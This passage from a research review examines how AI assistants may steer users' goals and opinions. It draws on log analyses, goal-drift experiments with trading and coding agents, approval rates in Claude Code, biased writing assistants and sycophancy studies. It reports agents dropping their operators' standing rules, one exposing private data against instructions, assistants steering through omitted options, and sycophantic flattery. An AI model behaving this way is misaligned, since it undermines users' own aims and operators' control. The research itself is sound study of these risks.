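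Franklin and colleagues describe a stricter version, drawn from an argument against subliminal influence. The test is whether a person can correctly understand why he has a preference. The founder explains that he wants twelve shops because one wouldn't pay him enough. His explanation is true but leaves out that the assistant hardly ever mentioned other ways to make one shop pay. He could be aware of every suggestion the assistant made and still not know this.

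The founder can also still change his mind in September, since he hasn't signed a lease. But he no longer wants to go back, so this protects him only if something makes him reconsider. It will protect him less as he spends money, because people tend to persist with failing projects they have already invested in, an effect that Kanwal and Tran include in their review. An assistant also can't steer him away from every step that is hard to undo, since even one bakery needs a lease and an oven. Being able to change his mind is most useful just before such a step. At that point, someone could work out the one-shop plan as carefully as the chain, so that he has a real alternative.

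The last test concerns meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Ashton and Franklin give the example of a person who enjoys a film but wishes she didn't, and one of them admits to disliking mushrooms but wanting to like them. If the founder had long wished to be less timid about money, the assistant's push towards growth may have been help that he wanted. If he had dreaded becoming someone who judges a bakery by its number of branches, the same push looks like manipulation. Meta-preferences could also distinguish Diana's digital trainer from Bob's recommender, which the numbers alone couldn't do, since Diana may want to enjoy exercise, while Bob presumably didn't want to believe in conspiracies.

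Ashton and Franklin concede that a system could first change someone's meta-preferences and then change his preferences with his apparent approval, though they don't know how easy this would be. But meta-preferences tend to be more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. This stability is a drawback, however, if other people taught her early on to want little for herself. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

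### Which tests work together

Part of the difficulty is that the founder's plan changed for two reasons, and applying any of these tests to the whole plan gives a single result for both. The combination of tests that holds up best would assess each reason separately. In January, the founder would set terms for the kinds of influence he welcomes, including any wishes about the sort of person he wants to become. The beliefs that influenced him would have to be accurate, and a dated record would show where each goal came from. Before taking the first step that is hard to undo, he would review that record, compare the chain with a properly costed one-shop plan, and decide whether he approves.

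The calculation of his income passes because he had agreed to hear about costs, the figure was correct, and he can explain why it matters. The repeated suggestions to open more shops fail because he had declined unrequested ideas about size, and because they left him falsely believing that only growth could raise his income. The combination still allows him to choose the chain after the review.

This combination would be harder for an assistant to manipulate than any of its parts. Even if the assistant had shaped his approval in September, he could still compare what happened with his terms from January. He can also revise those terms if he outgrows them, and the record would show when he did so and what he and the assistant had been discussing at the time.

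Omissions remain a weak point because the record doesn't include options that nobody raised. An accountant, or a second assistant with different leanings, would be more likely than the founder to notice a missing option. Setting the terms is also difficult, because few people begin a project with a view on how they would like to be influenced. The assistant would have to ask early on, and the way it asked could shape the answer.

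## Who sets the direction in recorded work

A dated record of proposals and decisions would have shown the founder how twelve shops became part of his plans. Few people keep such a record, but most work with an assistant leaves a conversation log, and researchers have started to reconstruct one from these logs. They look for who introduced each goal and requirement, and for signs that the work no longer fits the original request.

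### How CoTrace assigns credit

The most detailed reconstruction uses CoTrace, a method from Kim and colleagues that builds on their idea that a goal consists of an outcome and its requirements. A language model reads the conversation a few turns at a time and breaks each message into small actions, such as requesting, constraining or providing text. It labels each action as shaping the goal, carrying it out, or neither. It then lists the requirements for each outcome and who contributed each one.

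To trace influence, the software compares the turn that introduced a requirement with every earlier turn and keeps those with similar content. The language model scores the actions in those turns, giving 4 or 5 points to an action that deals directly with the requirement and 1 to 3 to one that only supplies context. Actions in the turn that introduced the requirement always get 5. Each party's total points determine its share of the credit.

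Suppose the charity's evaluation officer asks for a chart of graduates' wages, the assistant draws it, and seeing it prompts her to ask for a second chart by age group. Her new request scores 5. If the first chart scores 3 as context and nothing else counts, the assistant gets three-eighths of the credit for the second chart. But drawing a chart is carrying out a request, so those 3 points go to the assistant's execution score, and the officer gets all the credit for goal-shaping.

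The method also counts only requirements that someone states or adopts as binding. If the assistant's drafts have a warm tone that nobody mentions, the method doesn't count the tone as a requirement.

### Broad aims and small requirements

Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 public logs: 293 on writing, 177 on programming, 92 on data analysis and 76 on planning. Depending on the type of work, people did 75 to 89 per cent of the goal-shaping and models did 11 to 26 per cent. Models did 96 to 99 per cent of the execution. Because CoTrace counts a draft as execution, the models' measured share of goal-shaping probably misses much of how drafts influence later requests.

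The models rarely shaped the overall outcome, but they contributed more to sub-tasks and most to individual requirements. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did.

The requirements that assistants added were mostly details, such as technical constraints, assumptions about the software and checks for correctness. In programming and data analysis, users rarely stated some of these kinds of requirements themselves. In writing and planning, the assistants' requirements mostly resembled the users' own. A user may be glad to leave the number of decimal places to an assistant, so it is not a warning sign in itself if the assistant supplies a large share of the details.

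### Four kinds of indirect influence

After the opening turns, a growing number of users' requirements were responses to something the assistant had done. One of the researchers sorted a sample of these cases into four kinds, in which either party can influence the other. The examples below apply the four kinds to the officer's report.

- Underspecified intent: one party gives a broad aim or hints at a preference, and the other turns it into a requirement. The officer asks for something the board can take in quickly, and the assistant sets a limit of two pages.
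- Artifact-triggered elaboration: a draft or other material leads someone to think of a new requirement. The officer sees one chart and asks for another.
- Problem-triggered revision: one party exposes a difficulty and the other adds a requirement to deal with it. The assistant reports that 14 trainees have no recorded wage, and the officer asks for a note under the chart.
- Interactional steering: one party offers options, asks for advice or a working program, or invites a next step, and the other answers with a requirement. The assistant offers to continue with growth or with staffing, and the officer chooses growth.

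The researchers then classified 60 requirements by hand. Of the 30 that users created, 18 followed a draft or other material from the assistant, 4 followed a vague aim or preference, and 3 followed steering. The other 5 were unclear. Of the 30 that assistants created, 14 filled in a user's vague intent and 11 followed steering. In 9 of those 11, the user had asked for something that runs, such as a program, and the assistant added instructions for setting it up or using it.

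The 18 cases are consistent with the claim that operators mostly react to what they see in a draft. They are also consistent with the view that corrections keep operators in charge, since someone who asks for a flaw to be fixed may be defending exactly what she wanted at the start. The classification shows what prompted each requirement, but not whether the requirement changed the direction of the work.

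People also influence each other indirectly, but perhaps less often. Kim and colleagues had ten people each plan one trip with a language model and another with a human partner. Indirect influence made up 25 per cent of the influential messages in conversations with the model and 15 per cent in those between people. Human partners more often acknowledged a suggestion and settled it within a few turns. The study had only five human pairs, and they were planning holidays, so it can't show that the same holds for work.

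### Why agents seem to shape goals less

An agent is an assistant that acts through tools, for instance by running code or editing files. Kim and colleagues compared the chat logs with logs of people working with agents and found that the agents introduced a much smaller share of the requirements.

| Type of work | Share introduced by chat assistants | Share introduced by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 33% | 5% |
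| Data analysis | 47% | 6% |
| Planning | 38% | 18% |

This could mean that agents leave more decisions to people, or that they make decisions without announcing them. For example, an agent that drops the 14 trainees with no recorded wage from an average has made a choice that matters to the report, but CoTrace records no requirement unless someone states one. The two sets of logs also differ in their users and models.

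A simulation removed those differences. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played both user and assistant on writing, planning and data analysis tasks. In one version, the assistant had to send a message before each use of its tools, while in the other, messages were optional. Across 288 runs, assistants introduced 43 per cent of the requirements when they had to write first and 25 per cent when they didn't. When messages were optional, 71 per cent of those the assistants sent reported something they had already done.

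Requiring the assistant to send a message gives it more say in the stated requirements, but also gives the operator a chance to object before the work changes. The lower share for silent agents is weak evidence that they steer less.

Vague instructions had a larger effect. The assistant's share of requirements rose from 31 to 70 per cent when the researchers told the simulated user to give only loose hints, and to 51 per cent when the user asked open questions and invited next steps. This fits the assumption in the small model of the loop that a proposal moves the work further when the request is loose.

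However, part of the jump to 70 per cent probably reflects a change in how many requirements each version contributed to the total. With vague instructions, the assistant's share rose by 32 points in the version with compulsory messages and by 18 points in the other, yet the combined share rose by 39 points, more than in either version.

The number of requirements in a session had almost no correlation with the quality of the result, although this is weak evidence about whether it matters who introduces them. Final outputs met 75 per cent of the assistants' requirements and 63 per cent of the users'. But assistants fully carried out 35 per cent of their own requirements in the same turn that they introduced them, so users first learned of these requirements when they were already part of the work. Without those cases, the assistants' rate falls to 62 per cent, about the same as the users'.

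### How reliable the shares are

CoTrace uses a language model, mostly OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to do the judging. One of the researchers checked samples of its output and agreed with over 90 per cent of the goals, requirements and influence labels. In most of the incorrect influence labels, the model had picked the wrong author. It sometimes credited the user with a requirement that the assistant had derived from the user's broad goal, which makes the assistant's role look smaller than it was.

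The researchers also added random errors to the judge's output. Even with 30 per cent of the labels corrupted, people still did most of the goal-shaping, and the models' share still grew with specificity. But real errors can lean in one direction, and the totals also vary by judge. GPT-5.2 traced 37 per cent of requirements to the assistant's messages, while Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, traced 77 per cent.

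Stronger judges agreed more closely on which conversations had the most user direction, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The comparisons between broad and narrow goals are therefore more reliable than any exact percentage. The logs come from models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, and later assistants may take more or less initiative. The simulations used newer models, but a language model playing a user may accept suggestions that a person responsible for the result would refuse.

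### When the work leaves the request

Work can also move away from a request without anyone adding a requirement. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a user explains a task bit by bit. The researchers cut up 600 instructions that models can normally follow in one go, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn.

In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. The correct answer is five hours, but a model that answers before the message about melting will get three. The example tests whether the model abandons that first answer once it has the last fact.

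Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39 per cent lower when the models received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. When the same pieces were put into a single message, the models kept 95 per cent of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. With the pieces in separate messages, each model's best attempts were only 16 per cent worse, but the gap between its best and worst attempts more than doubled.

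Laban and colleagues found that models answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions and then relied on their own faulty answers. Long replies contained more assumptions, which could leave a model unable to tell what the user had asked for from what it had written itself. In the officer's report, the assistant could similarly guess in round one that the board wants recommendations, and by round ten give that guess the same weight as her instructions.

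Reminders improved GPT-4o's scores. On four of the tasks, it scored 59 when the instructions arrived in pieces, 77 when the user restated everything at the end, and 93 when it had the full instruction from the start. Restating all earlier instructions in each turn is more realistic, because nobody knows in advance which turn will be the last, but it raised the score only to 65. Pasting the brief back into the conversation therefore helps the assistant much as rereading it helps the operator, though neither fully reverses the drift.

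The simulated user only supplied the next fact and never objected to a wrong answer, as a real user sometimes would. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how assistants handle gradual instructions than of how bad the results are when a person supervises the work. It also predates the current generation of models.

The later experiment by Laban and colleagues, in which 19 models edited documents for twenty rounds without supervision, suggests that such losses are mostly sudden. In individual runs, most edits left the document nearly intact, but a few did serious harm, often lowering the score by 10 to 30 points at once. These failures accounted for about 80 per cent of all the damage, although it looked gradual when averaged across runs. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, had at least one such failure in 38 per cent of its runs.

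For an operator who checks only now and then, five clean rounds are therefore weak evidence that the sixth will be clean. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly altered it, and a changed figure is harder to notice than a missing page. Of the 19 models, 17 handled Python code without loss, but the damage to prose and unusual formats was much greater. The final score of OpenAI's models rose quickly, from 15 to 72 in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

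### Agents that leave the goal they were given

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, looked for movement towards a rival goal, which has a particular direction, unlike errors and forgotten facts. They had language models run a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. Each quarter, the agent bought and sold shares that served one goal at the expense of the other. It also received news items and emails from clients and colleagues favouring the rival goal, but none contained an order to adopt it.

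The researchers scored drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure. An agent that put 80 per cent of its budget into the right shares without pressure and 60 per cent with it scored 0.2. After 30 quarters, agents told simply to maximise profit had drifted by 0.51 to 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions had drifted by 0.25 to 0.37. An emphatic instruction to ignore the other goal greatly reduced the drift.

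Drift was harder to prevent when the agent had to change course. In another version, it first pursued profit as a means of cutting emissions later, then had to recognise when to switch. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially, and they drifted more the longer they had pursued profit. They were worse at selling the old shares than at buying the right new ones. An operator who changes the purpose of a report may see the same thing if the assistant adds sections that fit the new purpose but leaves the old ones in place.

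To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking period with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction explained little of it. They also filled the record with nonsense replies in the agent's name, and agents became more likely to continue the nonsense as the number of examples grew. Agents seemed to copy the past behaviour in their record, though the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

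Newer models mostly pass the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran it on models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found practically no drift over 30 quarters. But when these models took over a fund that the older GPT-4o-mini had already steered away from its goal, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the different versions of the test.

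If this carries over to documents, an operator can't reset the direction of her work just by switching to a better assistant, because the draft she gives it already reflects earlier choices.

Menon and colleagues also reversed the goal halfway through by rewriting the agent's original instructions. Standard versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, an Alibaba model, kept pursuing the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. The test was unusually hard because no new message announced the change, and operators who change their minds normally tell the assistant. In a related test, a user's message contradicted the original instructions, and the researchers marked models down for obeying it. If an operator had sent the message to correct her own instructions, obeying it would be the right response.

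Coding agents are a less artificial case. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents a standing rule and then twelve programming requests in a row. One rule, for a payment service, told the agent to save time by skipping a repeated security check. The code contained comments with arguments that skipping the check was unsafe. GPT-5 mini obeyed the rule at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking the rule in every run.

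GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave up rules that conflicted with security or privacy, and seldom gave up rules that protected them. This resembles a default preference for security and privacy that strengthens as reasons to follow it accumulate in the conversation. Grok Code Fast 1, an xAI model, did the opposite in one test, exposing private data against its instructions. Saebo and colleagues note that the projects were small and the rules somewhat contrived. Without the comments, the agents broke far fewer rules.

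An agent's performance doesn't always decline steadily over a long run. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes *Vending-Bench*, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to how full the model's working memory was.

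### What approvals and interruptions reveal

In most of these experiments, no person was watching. Evidence about supervision comes mainly from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 sessions and reported that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If one round takes five minutes, that is 240 rounds a week. In the small model, a careful operator's goal moved halfway to the assistant's lean after 640 rounds, which would take under three weeks at that pace.

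By default, Claude Code asks permission before each action. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93 per cent of these requests. It also reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of their sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. According to Blockchain News, experienced users interrupt more often than new users, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent.

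These figures all come from Anthropic's research, which treats the trend as a gradual build-up of trust. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, adds that part of the rise may come from users changing the default setting to give the agent the independence they prefer as they learn what it can do. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may give it different work than newer users do.

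The pattern is still evidence that experienced users keep supervising. They seem to move from checking each step to watching the work as a whole and stepping in when something looks wrong. This can be a better use of attention, since a person who reads every command may lose sight of what the commands are for. But it works only if the user can see the problem, and it is easier to notice and interrupt an agent that is editing the wrong file than one whose sensible edits are slowly enlarging the project.

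An operator can approve most of an agent's requests and still keep firm control of the work. If the agent asks permission 20 times in a session and she approves each request with a probability of 0.93, independently of the others, she will refuse at least once in 77 per cent of sessions. A single refusal at the right moment can decide the direction of the work. But the same approval rate would result if she never read the requests and refused a few by accident, or if the agent had learned to ask only for what she usually allows.

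Approving a command also decides only whether it may run now. The officer approved 100 per cent of the steps in her report, and it still became a case for expansion. To judge who is steering, a researcher would need to know what each request contained, what the operator wanted at that point, and what she would have done without the proposal.

AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that Claude Code pauses to ask for clarification about twice as often as people interrupt it. These pauses give people more chances to state their goals. Under Kim and colleagues' classification, however, a question that offers options is also a form of steering, so more questions don't necessarily give people more control.

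Outside researchers are beginning to get access to such data. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot of Anthropic Insights, a system in which Claude reads conversations and answers researchers' questions about them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, received summaries of about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from April and May 2026. The sample spanned a model release so that METR could compare how people used the tool in the weeks before and after it.

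According to the appendix, if Claude has to answer a question about every conversation, it will give an answer even when the conversation doesn't support one. This is a problem for using the system to study drift, because Claude, if asked how each user's goal changed, would probably find a change in every conversation. The pilot also left out business accounts and took a new random sample for each study, so it couldn't follow one person's goals over several months, the period in which the small model predicts the largest changes.

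### Whether details add up to a different aim

The logs support part of the worry about proposals, since they show that people usually set the broad aim while assistants supply a good share of the details. Accepted details can also accumulate until they change the aim, as they did in the officer's report, but we can't tell how often this happens by counting requirements.

Suppose her finished report has 30 requirements, 22 introduced by her and 8 by the assistant. By that count, she led the work. If her 22 concern sources, length and layout, while the assistant's 8 include the recommendations, the section on growth and a forecast of demand, then the assistant determined what the report argues. If the assistant's 8 concern only fonts and file names, it did not. The share is the same in both cases, and both logs would list the overall outcome as a report for the board.

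None of these studies has shown the second step, a change in the user's own goal. CoTrace's log analysis traces where requirements came from but doesn't test whether they changed the purpose they were meant to serve. The experiments on gradual instructions and long editing fixed the desired result in advance. In the tests of goal drift, the agent drifted from a goal that someone else had set, and there was no operator present whose own goal could have changed in response.

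To test directly whether assistants shape their users' goals, researchers could give many people the same brief and randomly assign each person an assistant that proposes additions or one that only carries out instructions. Each person would write down their aim before and after the work. Readers who didn't know which assistant each person had used would then say what the finished document argues for. The group whose assistant only carries out instructions is essential as a comparison because people also revise their aims when they write alone.

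## Whether people's views and goals move, and for how long

Researchers have run part of that experiment with writing tools. They randomly assign people to write alone or with an assistant whose suggestions lean one way, then ask the writers for their opinions, such as whether social media is good for society. They don't ask about goals, which can stay the same when opinions change. The charity's evaluation officer, for example, could come to think better of charities that grow without wanting her report to argue for expansion.

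### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 US adults to write a reply of at least five sentences on the social media question in a mock online discussion. About a third of them wrote alone. The others used an autocomplete tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. Hidden instructions steered the suggestions in favor of social media in one group and against it in the other. Participants could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for a new one or keep typing.

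People whose writing tool made suggestions favourable to social media were about twice as likely as people who wrote alone to argue that it is good for society. The critical tool had an equally large effect in the other direction. Convenience explains part of this, because people who finished in under 160 seconds followed the tool most closely. But those who took four to six minutes still leaned towards its position about half as much. Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion and took 11.5 per cent entirely from the tool.

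In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of the people who had used the favourable tool said social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The favourable tool shifted answers by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) and the critical one by 0.19. If answers followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.22 would mean a 56 per cent chance that a random user of the favourable tool was more positive than a random person who wrote alone, up from 50 per cent with no shift. The posts themselves shifted by 0.5 standard deviations, so the tools changed what people wrote more than what they said they believed.

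Few participants noticed the slant in the tool's suggestions. Among those who agreed with the tool's side, 10 per cent called the suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed. More than half of those who disagreed called them balanced and reasonable. The researchers asked about participants' earlier views only at the end, so these figures depend on what participants remembered of those views.

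The experiment covered one topic, which the researchers chose partly because few people have entrenched views on it. The task took about six minutes, and the survey followed in the same session. Someone who has just written a favourable post may also give a favourable survey answer to stay consistent, and may not hold that view the next day. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift was probably short-lived but did not test this.

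Participants might also have changed their minds simply because the suggestions contained good arguments. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* tested this possibility in two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about important public issues. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the tool's position, and they moved more when people wrote with the tool than when they read its suggestions as ordinary text. Most people noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them.

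Working a view into one's own draft therefore seems to affect people's views more than reading it alone. An operator who edits proposals into a document under her own name is more like the people who used the tool than those who only read.

The researchers also warned some participants about the bias, either before or after they used the tool, but neither warning reduced its influence. Warnings did help the simulated users in Chandra and colleagues' study, who only had to discount a chatbot's replies. A real writer has the harder task of working out which of her own sentences she would have written without the tool, and a general warning doesn't tell her that. This may be one reason the warnings failed. A warning that listed the arguments the tool had left out might work better.

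### Learning an assistant's bias over hundreds of rounds

An assistant has only a few chances to influence someone writing a short post. Glickman and Sharot studied much longer series of much simpler judgements in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). Their experiments involved 1,401 people, with about 50 in each of the main groups.

In the first stage, 50 people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and decided whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Half the arrays were more sad, but participants labelled 53 per cent of all the arrays as more sad. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these labels, and it labelled 65 per cent of new arrays as more sad.

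A new group of 50 people first judged arrays alone, then judged 300 more with the network. For each of those 300, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. When the two answers differed, they switched about a third of the time.

Switching shows only that people deferred to the network on that array. To find out whether they had learned its bias, the researchers looked at participants' first answers, given before they saw the network's answer. Participants first answered "sad" for 50 per cent of the arrays at baseline and 61 per cent in the last block of 50.

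If those first answers had closed a constant fraction of the remaining gap to the network's 65 per cent on each trial, that fraction would have been about half a per cent. The small model used a value ten times as large for s, the rate at which accepted work moves the operator's goal. The two rates are not interchangeable, because the experiment measured how people judge faces rather than how they change their aims. But it shows that a shift far too small to notice on a single trial can become large after 300.

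#### Why the network leaned further than the people

A network that learns to predict labels scores best if it always gives the more likely label, so it can turn a slight preference into a fixed rule. Suppose people label 35 clearly sad arrays as sad 80 per cent of the time, 35 clearly happy ones 20 per cent of the time, and 30 ambiguous ones 60 per cent of the time. On average they call 28 + 7 + 18 = 53 of the 100 arrays sad. The network would call all the clearly sad and ambiguous arrays sad, 65 in total. The split in this example is invented to match the two totals in the experiment.

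When labels are noisier, a slight preference decides the answer on more arrays. Glickman and Sharot trained the network on four sets of labels to check this.

| Labels used for training | Correct labels | Lean towards "sad" in the labels | Lean in the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| True labels with 3 per cent switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
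| Participants' labels | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random labels | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

When the labels are random, the faces don't help predict them. The network does best by labelling every array sad, which matches 53 per cent of the labels. The same could happen wherever a system learns to predict inconsistent human judgements, possibly including ratings of drafts, but this experiment covered only faces.

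#### People in place of the network

Other people did not amplify the bias. In a second version of the experiment, a new group learned from the first group's answers and then judged fresh arrays, as the network had. They labelled 55 per cent as sad, which was not reliably different from the first group's 53 per cent. When 50 further participants saw the second group's answers instead of the network's, they labelled 51.5 per cent of arrays as sad, compared with 50.6 per cent at baseline, a difference that could easily be chance. They changed their answers in only 11 per cent of disagreements.

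The network had a stronger bias than the people, but participants may also have trusted it more because it was an AI. To separate these effects, the researchers misled two more groups about whose answers they were seeing. Participants who believed the network was a person labelled 55 per cent of arrays as sad in the last block, and those who believed people's answers came from an AI labelled about the same share. Both the stronger bias and the "AI" label therefore contributed to the network's influence.

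#### An accurate algorithm

People also learn from a system that is right. In another task, participants estimated what percentage of a field of dots was moving to the right. People who worked only with an algorithm that overestimated the percentage by about 25 points became biased in the same direction, by about 5 points on average. Among people who worked only with an algorithm that was always correct, the average error fell by 3.6 points. Both groups gave their own estimates before seeing the algorithm's, so they can't simply have copied it.

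In a version of the experiment where each participant worked with both algorithms, the accurate one changed people's estimates about as much as the biased one. A shift towards an assistant's judgement is therefore not in itself a sign of harm. Researchers can check whether people's estimates improved by counting the dots, but they have no comparable count for the officer's view of how much space a report should give to growth.

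All these results concern perception. Glickman and Sharot also leave open whether the bias lasts once people stop working with the system.

### Conversations in which the chatbot gave way

The best evidence that people keep their views comes from open debate. For *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 US adults and gave each person one of 50 controversial questions, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Participants first rated their agreement and wrote their reasons. One group then read a statement against their view and could search the web. The others spent at least ten minutes debating a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and instructed to take the opposite side. For half of these people, the chatbot also had details such as their age, occupation and stated reasons.

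On a five-point scale, people's ratings changed by an average of 0.75 points after reading the statement, 0.87 after debating the standard chatbot and 0.93 after debating the personalised one. After the researchers allowed for differences between topics, debating the standard chatbot changed ratings by 0.12 points more than reading did, and debating the personalised one by 0.18 points more. Neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero.

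The chatbots moved much further, by 1.2 and 1.5 points. To measure this, the researchers had each chatbot rate its agreement with the proposal after the conversation. The average distance between the person and the standard chatbot fell from 3.5 points to 1.7, mostly because the chatbot moved.

This supports the view that operators stay in charge, since even a chatbot told to disagree drifted towards its user's views. But an assistant that gives way this easily may also fail to tell the officer that her case for expansion is weak.

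The debates had little more effect than reading, but people in every group changed their ratings. Of the 166 who debated a chatbot, 73 changed their opinion. In 22 of the 84 conversations with the standard chatbot, the gap narrowed mainly because the person moved. The main measure ignores direction, so a participant who became more opposed counts the same as one who was persuaded.

The study is also too small to rule out a modest effect. With about 83 people per group, its results are compatible with a standard chatbot having an effect of anywhere from −0.2 to 0.5 points. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations, which Jakesch and colleagues detected with about 500 people per group, would be roughly 0.2 points on this scale.

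### Goals written by a model

Chi, Rietsche and colleagues studied goals directly in *Optimized but Unowned* (2026). In early 2026, they recruited 470 adults in the United States who had not yet made New Year's resolutions. Everyone wrote at least 100 words about the past year. One group then wrote three personal goals. The other group received three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections and copied them word for word, so that both groups typed a similar amount.

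The model's goals scored 4.7 out of 5 on the usual checklist (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound), while the goals that people wrote themselves scored 3.7. Another language model assigned the scores, but human raters found a similar gap in a sample of 90 goals.

Participants nevertheless felt less attached to the model's goals than to their own. They rated how well the goals reflected what they truly wanted, giving the model's an average of 4.9 out of 7 and their own 6.3. Their sense of ownership averaged 4.2 for the model's goals and 6.2 for their own.

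Two weeks later, 332 people returned and reported whether they had taken at least one concrete step towards each goal. Of those with their own goals, 72.8 per cent had acted on two or more, compared with 46.6 per cent of those with the model's goals.

An assistant evidently can't make a goal someone's own just by wording it well and having her type it out. People's sense of ownership of the goals they received was still about 4.2 after two weeks, and their commitment hardly changed. This counts against the strongest worry about proposals, that people simply adopt whatever goal an assistant suggests.

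The experiment did not test whether anyone's goals changed. Participants did not state their goals before the model suggested some, so there was no baseline. The model also based its suggestions on their own reflections and may often have suggested things they already wanted. Because everyone received or wrote goals, the 46.6 per cent doesn't show how many people did something they would not have done without the model. All the actions were self-reported.

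The researchers attribute the gap mainly to ownership. In their statistical analysis, people's initial sense of ownership over their goals accounted for 32 per cent of the difference in later action. But the researchers did not assign ownership at random, so another factor could have affected both ownership and action. For example, if the model misread someone's reflection, the resulting goal would feel less like their own and would also be less worth pursuing.

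Participants with less general confidence in their abilities lost about 55 per cent more of their sense of ownership. Chi and colleagues point out that these people may be the most likely to ask an AI system for help.

Assistants can also help people write their own goals, which seems to avoid some of the problem without adding much motivation. Chi and colleagues describe two 2026 studies by Schimpf and colleagues. In one, chatbots that offered guidance and feedback helped people write better goals, but did not make them more committed or more inclined to act. In the other, people made more progress on career goals over two weeks with an AI coach than with no support, but no more than with a written questionnaire that prompted the same reflection.

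### What happens over several weeks

Studies of advice can also show whether influence reaches people's actions. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) studied people who had talked to an AI system for 20 minutes. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), these people reported following its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships. The title of Luettgau and colleagues' paper, cited in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), says that the advice did not improve well-being.

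Following advice doesn't necessarily mean adopting a new goal. Someone who sees a doctor about her knee because a chatbot told her to probably wanted a healthy knee already, so the advice likely changed only how she pursued that goal. People also don't follow all the advice they get. *Tailored to you* mentions a 2026 experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants rarely adopted moral advice when an AI system gave bad reasons for it.

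In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters with an AI system every other day, while the others used no AI system in the study. Those in the AI groups talked to a sycophantic version that affirmed their views, a neutral version that presented several perspectives, or a version that challenged them. The system kept no memory of earlier conversations.

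Compared with the neutral version of the assistant, the sycophantic version reduced people's preference for advice from friends and family over advice from a machine by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The difference appeared early and lasted throughout the three weeks. People with the sycophantic version also became somewhat less satisfied with their social lives (5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.7 in the neutral group), though they spent as much time with others.

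Among the results on repeated use, this one comes closest to preference shaping. The way an assistant behaved changed whom people wanted to ask for advice, by about 0.2 standard deviations. The study didn't measure whether people also changed the goals they wanted advice for.

The influence also showed little sign of building up from one conversation to the next. People felt increasingly understood by the system, but other measures taken after each conversation stayed level or fell slightly. One of these was how certain people felt of their own perspective, and on average the sycophantic group was no more certain than the neutral group. This differs from the spiral that Chandra and colleagues simulated, but the real participants talked about personal dilemmas, not claims with a true or false answer, and they had friends and family who could disagree with them.

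Findings from single conversations are also mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research in which one conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. But in their additional study of 1,099 people, one such conversation did not lead participants to blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

Other people might bring an operator back to her original goal. In another of their studies, 592 people discussed a personal situation with the sycophantic or the neutral version, then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic version felt 0.26 standard deviations more strongly that they had already talked about it enough.

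An agreeable assistant might leave the officer feeling that her report needs no further discussion. The pull back to her original goal (r in the small model) could then weaken, and her goal could drift further even if each draft affected her no more than before. This is only a possibility, because the researchers measured how people felt about a future conversation, not whether they had one.

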